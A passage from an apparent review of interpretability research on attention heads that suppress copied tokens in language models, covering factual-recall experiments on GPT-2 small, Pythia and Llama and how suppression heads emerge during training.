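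Using attribution on the logit difference, they identified a "memory head", L15H7, which favours the true capital, and an "in-context head", which favours the false one. They then multiplied each head's output by a constant tuned on 200 prompts. Strengthening the memory head raised true answers only from 43% to 50%, but multiplying its output by a negative number produced 86% false answers and 4% true ones.

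The gain of 7 percentage points is far below the 46 points in GPT-2 small, but Pythia-1.4B started much higher, and all three models ended near 50%. Ortu and colleagues suggest that their broader range of topics, the form of the prompts or their narrower intervention could explain the difference. Campregher and colleagues say that true answers never exceeded 20% in this experiment, which doesn't match the results on the full dataset.

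It's unclear whether L15H7 recalls facts. Attribution on the difference between "Warsaw" and "London" can't show whether the head raises the first or lowers the second. Yu and colleagues also split the head's OV matrix into its main directions and found that many correspond to geographical words, such as "Italian" and "Naples". But a head can write along such a direction with either sign, so this identifies the head's topic but not whether it promotes or suppresses those words.

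Before Yu and colleagues reversed the head, 7,961 of the model's answers began by repeating the prompt's wording, "The capital of [country] is". Afterward, 57,440 did, and 92% of those went on to give the false capital. The head may therefore normally suppress copying of the whole sentence. On CounterFact, the same interventions reduced both true and false answers and produced more invalid ones.

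### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing any copy

Ortu and colleagues describe GPT-2 small's factual mechanism as concentrated in L10H7 and L11H10, but they also explain that these heads work by suppressing the false word. The heads might suppress words that the model represents as false, or they might suppress any word that the model is about to copy, as McDougall and colleagues found for L10H7 on ordinary text. The "Redefine" prompts can't distinguish these explanations, because the copied word is always false.

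Campregher and colleagues therefore put the true word in the first sentence as well: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make "Apple" less likely if they suppress any copied word, but should make little difference if they suppress only falsehoods.

The share of true answers fell steadily as α rose. GPT-2 small gave the true word less than 90% of the time at α = 5 and less than 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy also fell below 70% at α = 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". Strengthening these heads therefore suppresses correct facts too, which favours general copy suppression as the explanation.

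Strengthening the heads changes fewer answers when the statement is true than when it is false, but this doesn't mean that the heads prefer to suppress falsehoods. After a true statement, memory and copying both support "Apple", so it starts with a larger lead. Here is an invented example in which the heads lower the repeated word by the same amount in both prompts:

| Cut in the repeated word's logit | After "developed by Google" | After "developed by Apple" |
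|---|---|---|
| None | "Google" 16, "Apple" 13: answers "Google" | "Apple" 19, "the" 11: answers "Apple" |
| 4 | "Google" 12, "Apple" 13: answers "Apple" | "Apple" 15, "the" 11: answers "Apple" |
| 9 | "Google" 7, "Apple" 13: answers "Apple" | "Apple" 10, "the" 11: answers "the" |

A moderate cut makes the model appear more truthful, but a larger one makes it stop giving a fact that it learned in training and that also appears in the prompt.

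Direct attribution gave the correct sign, since L10H7 and L11H10 do favour the true word over the false one on the "Redefine" prompts. The label "factual recall" came from the choice of prompts. Every prompt contained a false word to copy, so a head that suppresses all copying would have favoured the true word every time. The intervention had the same bias, because the researchers always increased the heads' attention to the false word.

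Evidence from other tasks also supports general suppression. The two heads suppress the correct name in IOI sentences and the correct token in repeated random sequences, though neither task contains a false statement to reject. It is still unknown whether the heads suppress true and false copies equally. Researchers could test this by comparing how much the heads, at their normal strength, suppress the repeated word in each kind of prompt.

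Campregher and colleagues call the effect anti-induction, but their prompts can't distinguish it from copy suppression. A head that located the earlier "by" and suppressed the word after it would make "Google" less likely, as would copy suppression.

### Where the extra true answers came from

In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as in a question about who makes the "Honda Aviator". Campregher and colleagues scored these prompts separately. At α = 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 71% of them but in only 23% of the others. In those others, it gave neither word 45% of the time. About five in six of its true answers therefore came from prompts that already contained the answer.

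The model could have copied many of these answers from the subject. The intervention increased attention only to the false word, so the model could still copy "Honda" from the subject. Pythia-6.9B's results depended less on such copying, because the subject contained the answer in only 29% of its prompts. In the rest, the intervention still raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. Some of this gain probably came from facts the model had memorised but had ranked below the copied word.

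Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another problem with the data. GPT-2 small was supposed to know all 10,000 facts, but without the false statement, its top prediction was the true word for only 5,179 of them. For Pythia-6.9B the number was 9,137. They filtered the prompts again to keep only those where the model gave either the true word or the false one. Strengthening the heads fivefold, which they call ablation, still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%, so the main result doesn't depend on this error.

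### Differences between subject areas

Dotsinski and colleagues also sorted the GPT-2 prompts by topic. More than half were about vehicles or computers, and nearly all of those were about which company makes a product. The product's name usually begins with the company's. When they strengthened the heads, the model gave more true answers than false ones only for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. In every other category, it still mostly repeated the false word. The improvement was even smaller on MQuAKE, a second dataset with different topics, but only 228 prompts remained after filtering.

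Campregher and colleagues measured how each head's attribution changes with the type of answer. In GPT-2 small, the contributions of L10H7 and L11H10 varied in size but always favoured the true word. Changing the type of answer mattered much more than changing the type of subject.

Heads in Pythia-6.9B are more specialised. L20H18, one of the three that Ortu and colleagues strengthened, affects answers that are places or languages but has little effect on answers that are organisations. L24H5 favours the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when it is a language. Its average over the whole dataset is only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so ranking heads by their average would miss it.

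Campregher and colleagues take this as a sign that heads specialise more in larger models. They acknowledge that the evidence is weak, because the two models come from different families and differ in training data and design as well as size.

### Other prompts and a larger model

Replacing "Redefine" with another word changes how often GPT-2 small copies, but strengthening the heads increases the share of true answers in every case. In Dotsinski and colleagues' tests, that share rose from 1.9% to 31% with "Review" and from 6.3% to 50% with "Validate".

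The form of the sentences matters much more. Campregher and colleagues changed the first sentence to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and left the second as it was. Without any intervention, this raised the number of true answers from 412 to 2,186 out of 10,000. At α = 5, the model gave 7,651 true answers. When both sentences used the same longer form, beginning "Many people know", the model gave 10 true answers before the intervention and at most 3,297 after it. Exact repetition seems to strengthen copying, so the heads have more of it to suppress.

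Dotsinski and colleagues also turned the second sentence into a question: "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". This alone raised GPT-2 small's share of true answers to 49.8%, slightly more than strengthening the heads had achieved on the original prompts. The prompts in the Pythia-1.4B experiment were also questions, which may be one reason that model had less room to improve.

Strengthening the heads on these questions apparently raised the share to 94%, but this leaves out every answer that was neither word. The full counts are more informative:

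| GPT-2 small on 4,329 questions | True word | False word | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal attention | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Attention to the false word × 5 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The heads removed 1,996 false answers, but true answers rose by only 593, to 64% of the total. If the heads recalled facts, they should have turned more of the false answers into true ones.

The head-level result was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head, L27H20, that clearly favoured the false word, while support for the true word was spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true word, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

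Suppression may be more spread out in this model, as McDougall and colleagues suspected for Llama-2. Attribution may also have picked the wrong heads. About half of each word's final logit appeared only in the last layer, and Dotsinski and colleagues suspect that their method misses part of the process. Yan and Jia's results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggest that it could be missing the work of late MLPs, which do some of the suppressing in that model in response to attention.

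### Evidence from newer models

In 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capital-city test on 31 models, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3. Rewording the question alone, for example to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", shifted the share of true answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised false answers from 29% to 93%. In the newer models, unrelated text often had the opposite effect. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't intervene on heads, but such large swings make it risky to name a head after its effect on one kind of prompt.

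Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that a head's effect can reverse from one prompt to another. They removed heads from Gemma-2B one at a time and selected the four whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single false statement. For two of these heads, removal lowered that probability when a whole paragraph supported the false answer. Removing L9H3, for instance, raised it by 0.13 after the single statement and lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph. These are total effects, so the reversal could come from later components that respond differently.

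Making a model copy also seems easier than making it recall. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) steered Gemma2-2B and two other models by adding a vector to the residual stream, computed by comparing contexts relevant to the question with irrelevant ones. Restoring true answers took a vector ten times as strong as inducing copying did. The stronger vector worked only at the position of the false word, and it made the model's text much less fluent. Yu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they scaled the memory head in Pythia-1.4B.

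The false information can also be in a picture. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed models an image of a wolf howling at the sun and asked them to complete "The wolf is howling at the". They chose 20 attention heads that favoured "moon" and 20 that favoured "sun", then strengthened the first group's attention to the text and weakened the second group's attention to the image. This raised the share of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's answers that matched common knowledge from 27% to 74%.

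Weakening the "sun" heads' attention to images had no effect on a standard test of whether models can recognise objects. The researchers conclude that the model uses these heads specifically when an image conflicts with its knowledge. However, other heads might be enough for the easier test. A closer equivalent of Campregher and colleagues' experiment would be to show the model a picture of a wolf howling at the moon and check whether the same intervention makes "moon" less likely.

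## When suppression appears during training

Studying the fully trained GPT-2 small can show what L10H7 does, but not why training produced it. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they call speculative. They also warn that the reason a head forms may differ from its main use later. For instance, L10H7 might have begun to suppress related forms of a word only after it had formed for some other reason.

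### Three theories of formation

One theory, a version of the hedging guess, is that negative heads form to curb overconfidence where the model is so nearly certain of a token that more confidence would barely reduce the loss. To test it, McDougall and colleagues suggest taking a model saved just as a negative head is forming and finding the texts where the head reduces the loss most. If the theory is right, the model should already be nearly certain of the wrong token on those texts.

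Negative heads might instead form to curb naive copying by earlier heads. If so, negative heads should appear in saved checkpoints at about the same time as copying heads.

The remaining theory is that negative heads form to offset a side effect of using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does. The current token's embedding stays in the residual stream, and its dot product with itself is large, so without some correction the model would tend to predict " and" straight after " and". If so, negative heads should mostly attend to the current token early in training.

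L10H7's weak suppression of function words fits all three theories, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

### A stage when Pythia prefers the wrong name

In *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026), Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin tracked performance on the IOI task during the training of several Pythia models, each with 154 public checkpoints. By the end of training, the 160-million-parameter model's logit for "Mary" is higher than its logit for "John" by an average of 3.79. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the average difference was −0.75, and the model ranked the correct name above the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. The lowest accuracy was 29.3% in the 410M model and 36.3% in the 1B model.

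The 160M model was improving overall while this happened. Its average loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of the same model with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

However, the dip is in a comparison between two unlikely predictions. At training step 2,000, the model gave "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and its top prediction was neither name on almost 99% of prompts.

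Dahiya and Blondin traced the change to the second "John" by replacing the residual stream there in three early layers with random vectors of the same length. This raised the logit difference by 0.92 at step 2,000 and lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training. The information at that position hurts the early model's performance, but the finished model depends on it.

### Heads that copy the repeated name

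To find heads that cause the wrong preference, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn at the worst checkpoint. They kept the heads whose replacement helped the correct name, which left 21 of 144 in the 160M model. They then tested these heads together on new names and sentences.

A replacement output from another prompt can carry another name, which might compete with "John" and make the original output look harmful. To avoid tying the replacement to any one prompt or name, they used a control mean, which is each head's average output at the last token over many prompts in which no name repeats, with the names in both orders.

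Replacing the heads' outputs with these averages raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. The increase in the 160M model is about as large as its whole early preference for "John", although the prompts were different. Dahiya and Blondin also built 200 comparison sets from other heads in the same layers, matched for how they attend to the names and how strongly they write. On these prompts, replacing the chosen heads' outputs raised the difference by 1.09, while replacing those of any comparison set raised it by at most 0.06.

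The evidence is weaker in a second 160M model, analysed because it has checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. In that model, the control mean raised the logit difference by only 0.18. The best comparison set almost matched the chosen heads.

These experiments show that the heads favour the wrong name, but not that they copy it. A head could respond to a repeated name without carrying the name itself. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the heads' value vectors at the first "John", using those from a matching prompt with a different name there. Value vectors hold the information a head moves from a position. They left the second "John" in place.

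The heads favoured the substituted name, as they should if they copy. In the 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.03 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.26. Both logits moved in the same directions in the other models.

In the early model, mentioning a name twice raised its logit by less than the sum of the increases from each mention alone. This fits plain copying better than a mechanism that detects repeated names and gives them an extra boost.

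### The growth of L8H9

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the head that does most to correct the preference later. They replaced each head in the finished models with its average output and picked the one whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. In the 160M model this was L8H9, which suppresses "John". They then followed the same head back through training:

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Projection of the head's output onto "John" |
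|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

L8H9 was almost inactive on this task when the model was most wrong. Within the next 1,000 steps, it moved most of its attention to the repeated name. Its output kept growing long after that, even though its attention to that name dipped for a while.

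The projection is a form of direct attribution, so it doesn't measure how much the model relies on the head. Replacing L8H9's output at the end of training lowered the logit difference by 2.66, from 3.79 to 1.13, though the model still preferred the correct name on 78% of prompts. In the larger models, the drop was 1.76 for the corresponding head in the 410M model (L12H12) and 1.59 for the one in the 1B model (L11H0). Dahiya and Blondin chose each head because it had the largest drop, so the selection partly explains the size of these effects.

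### Moving the mature head into the early model

A head that becomes active as the model recovers may not have caused the recovery. To test whether it did, Dahiya and Blondin copied the mature head's query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the worst checkpoint. They left the early model's other weights unchanged and ran it normally.

| Model | Early logit difference | With the mature head's weights | At the end of training | Share of the gap closed |
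|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 3.79 | 35% |
| 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 3.09 | 68% |
| 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 3.23 | 41% |

Copying one head's mature weights was enough to reverse the average preference at all three model sizes. Copying those of eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11% of the gap, and slightly widened it in the 160M model. Some of the remaining gap comes from heads that promote the right name. In the 410M model, adding the eight strongest of these raised the share of the gap closed from 68% to 88%.

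Training had to change what L8H9 computes, not just amplify its output, because multiplying the early head's output by 16 only moved the logit difference from −0.75 to −0.54.

The transplanted head could read only what the early model's residual stream contained. Since the head helped so much, the stream at step 2,000 must already have held much of the information the head needs to find and suppress "John".

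### How these heads differ from L10H7

L8H9 improves the task score because it lowers the wrong name, whereas L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small lower the correct one. The same mechanism could produce both effects. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) also found that suppressing heads help Pythia with IOI. They suggest that the model already strongly predicts both names before these heads act, and that the heads then lower the name that occurs more often. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the name movers have mostly shifted the prediction to "Mary" by the time L10H7 acts.

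The way Tigges and colleagues selected heads could exaggerate the contrast. According to their main text, they counted a head only if ablating it lowered the logit difference. Ablating L10H7 raises it, so an equivalent head in Pythia would have failed this condition.

It is also unclear whether L8H9 performs copy suppression, because it could be responding to a signal that "John" has occurred before rather than to a prediction of "John". Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP layer's output in the finished 160M model with its output on a matching prompt where no name repeats. L8H9's attention to the second "John" fell from 0.93 to 0.68, and none of that drop came through the direct connection from the MLP layer to L8H9. But the replacement changes both the signs of repetition and the predictions that later components build from them, so it can't separate the two explanations.

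The copy suppression score that Tigges and colleagues used can't distinguish them either, because it comes from CSPA, which doesn't test why a head attends where it does. They also used a low cutoff of 10%.

A better test would remove only the copying heads' contribution to L8H9's query and see whether its attention to "John" falls. McDougall and colleagues did this for L10H7 by removing the name movers' contribution, but Dahiya and Blondin don't report an equivalent test.

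### Do copying and suppression appear together?

Tigges and colleagues tracked several kinds of attention heads in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000. Copy suppression heads appeared over the same period, at varying speeds and strengths. This overlap seems to conflict with the idea that copying develops before suppression.

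Part of the explanation is that the copy score doesn't measure whether a name mover copies the right name. For example, L4H6 in the 160M model becomes a name mover by Tigges and colleagues' measure after about 4 billion tokens, close to step 2,000. It is also one of the 21 heads that Dahiya and Blondin found pushing the model towards the wrong name at that step. A head can therefore be good at copying names before the rest of the model directs it to the right one.

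Timing also depends on how researchers detect each behaviour, so Dahiya and Blondin applied the same intervention to a group of copying heads and a group of suppressing heads in their densely saved 160M model. The copying heads were reliably harmful by step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint evaluated, so copying may have begun sooner. The suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. Accuracy was lowest in between, at step 2,850.

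Individual heads can also change roles after the circuit has formed. L4H6 suddenly stopped acting as a name mover at around 30 billion tokens, and other heads took over that role. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers and copy suppression heads together still accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the task. An early checkpoint can therefore contain the same kinds of heads as the finished model, but not necessarily in the same positions.

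### What the order says about the theories

In Pythia, copying appears before suppression, which fits the naive copying theory best. Under that theory, suppression corrects bad copies, so the bad copies must come first. At step 2,000, Pythia has heads that copy a wrong name, while the head that later suppresses that name is nearly inactive. McDougall and colleagues had suggested checking whether the two behaviors appear at the same time, but a delay is also consistent with the reasoning behind their test.

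McDougall and colleagues' version of the overconfidence theory fits less well, because a model that gives "John" a probability of 2.4% is far from certain. But 2.4% is still too high for a name that is always wrong here, and lowering it would reduce the loss. These prompts are also a poor guide to what shaped L8H9, since training rewards a head for its effect on ordinary text. The calibration measurements on GPT-2 small don't help explain what shaped the head, because they cover only the finished model.

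A shared embedding matrix can't explain L8H9, because Pythia uses separate matrices for embedding and unembedding. Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order in two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, each of which uses one matrix for both. At step 1,500, both models gave the wrong name a higher logit, and replacing the head that later contributed most had almost no effect. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other. But a head that formed to stop "to" from following "to" would attend to "to" and have little effect on either name, so it would also look inactive on this test, and the theory remains possible for GPT-2.

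Even for naive copying, the order in which the behaviours appear doesn't prove that one caused the other. Dahiya and Blondin point out that suppression might become useful only once copying exists, or the training data might lead models to learn copying sooner. They showed that the data alone can produce a similar dip by training ten tiny models on sequences of three symbols. In at least 90% of examples, the right answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the right answer was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on these exceptions during training. A common rule can therefore make a model get rarer exceptions wrong without any special link between copying heads and suppressing heads.

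### Training without a reward for copying sequences

Discouraging copying during training can test whether suppression depends on it. In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one model, they left a token out of the loss if it had followed the same token earlier in the text. If "Barack Obama" appears twice, for example, the second "Obama" doesn't count toward the loss. This removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss.

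The resulting model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's, but the model still formed heads that look suppressive. Şahin and colleagues took the ten heads that attended most to the token that induction would predict, and mean-ablated them one at a time. Six had been lowering that token's probability.

This is only partial evidence of suppression, because a head can make a token less likely by promoting others. Şahin and colleagues projected the six heads' outputs onto the unembedding vectors and found that the heads mostly promoted different tokens. They didn't test whether the heads respond to an earlier prediction.

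The training method also penalizes copying sequences. Because it excludes every repeated pair from the loss, the token that followed an earlier "Barack" is never the right answer after a later one at the positions that still count, so lowering that token's probability always reduces the loss. The method still rewards copying single words into new contexts, which is the kind of copying that L10H7 often corrects. The experiment therefore shows that suppressing heads can form when copying sequences brings no reward, but not that they can form without copying.

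The small transformers in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* are a clearer exception to "copying first, then correction", because their suppressing heads can't read the copying heads' output. The paper describes the suppressing heads as slightly adjusting the dominant copying head and helping to calibrate it, which is closer to the overconfidence theory. However, sorting lists is very different from predicting text.
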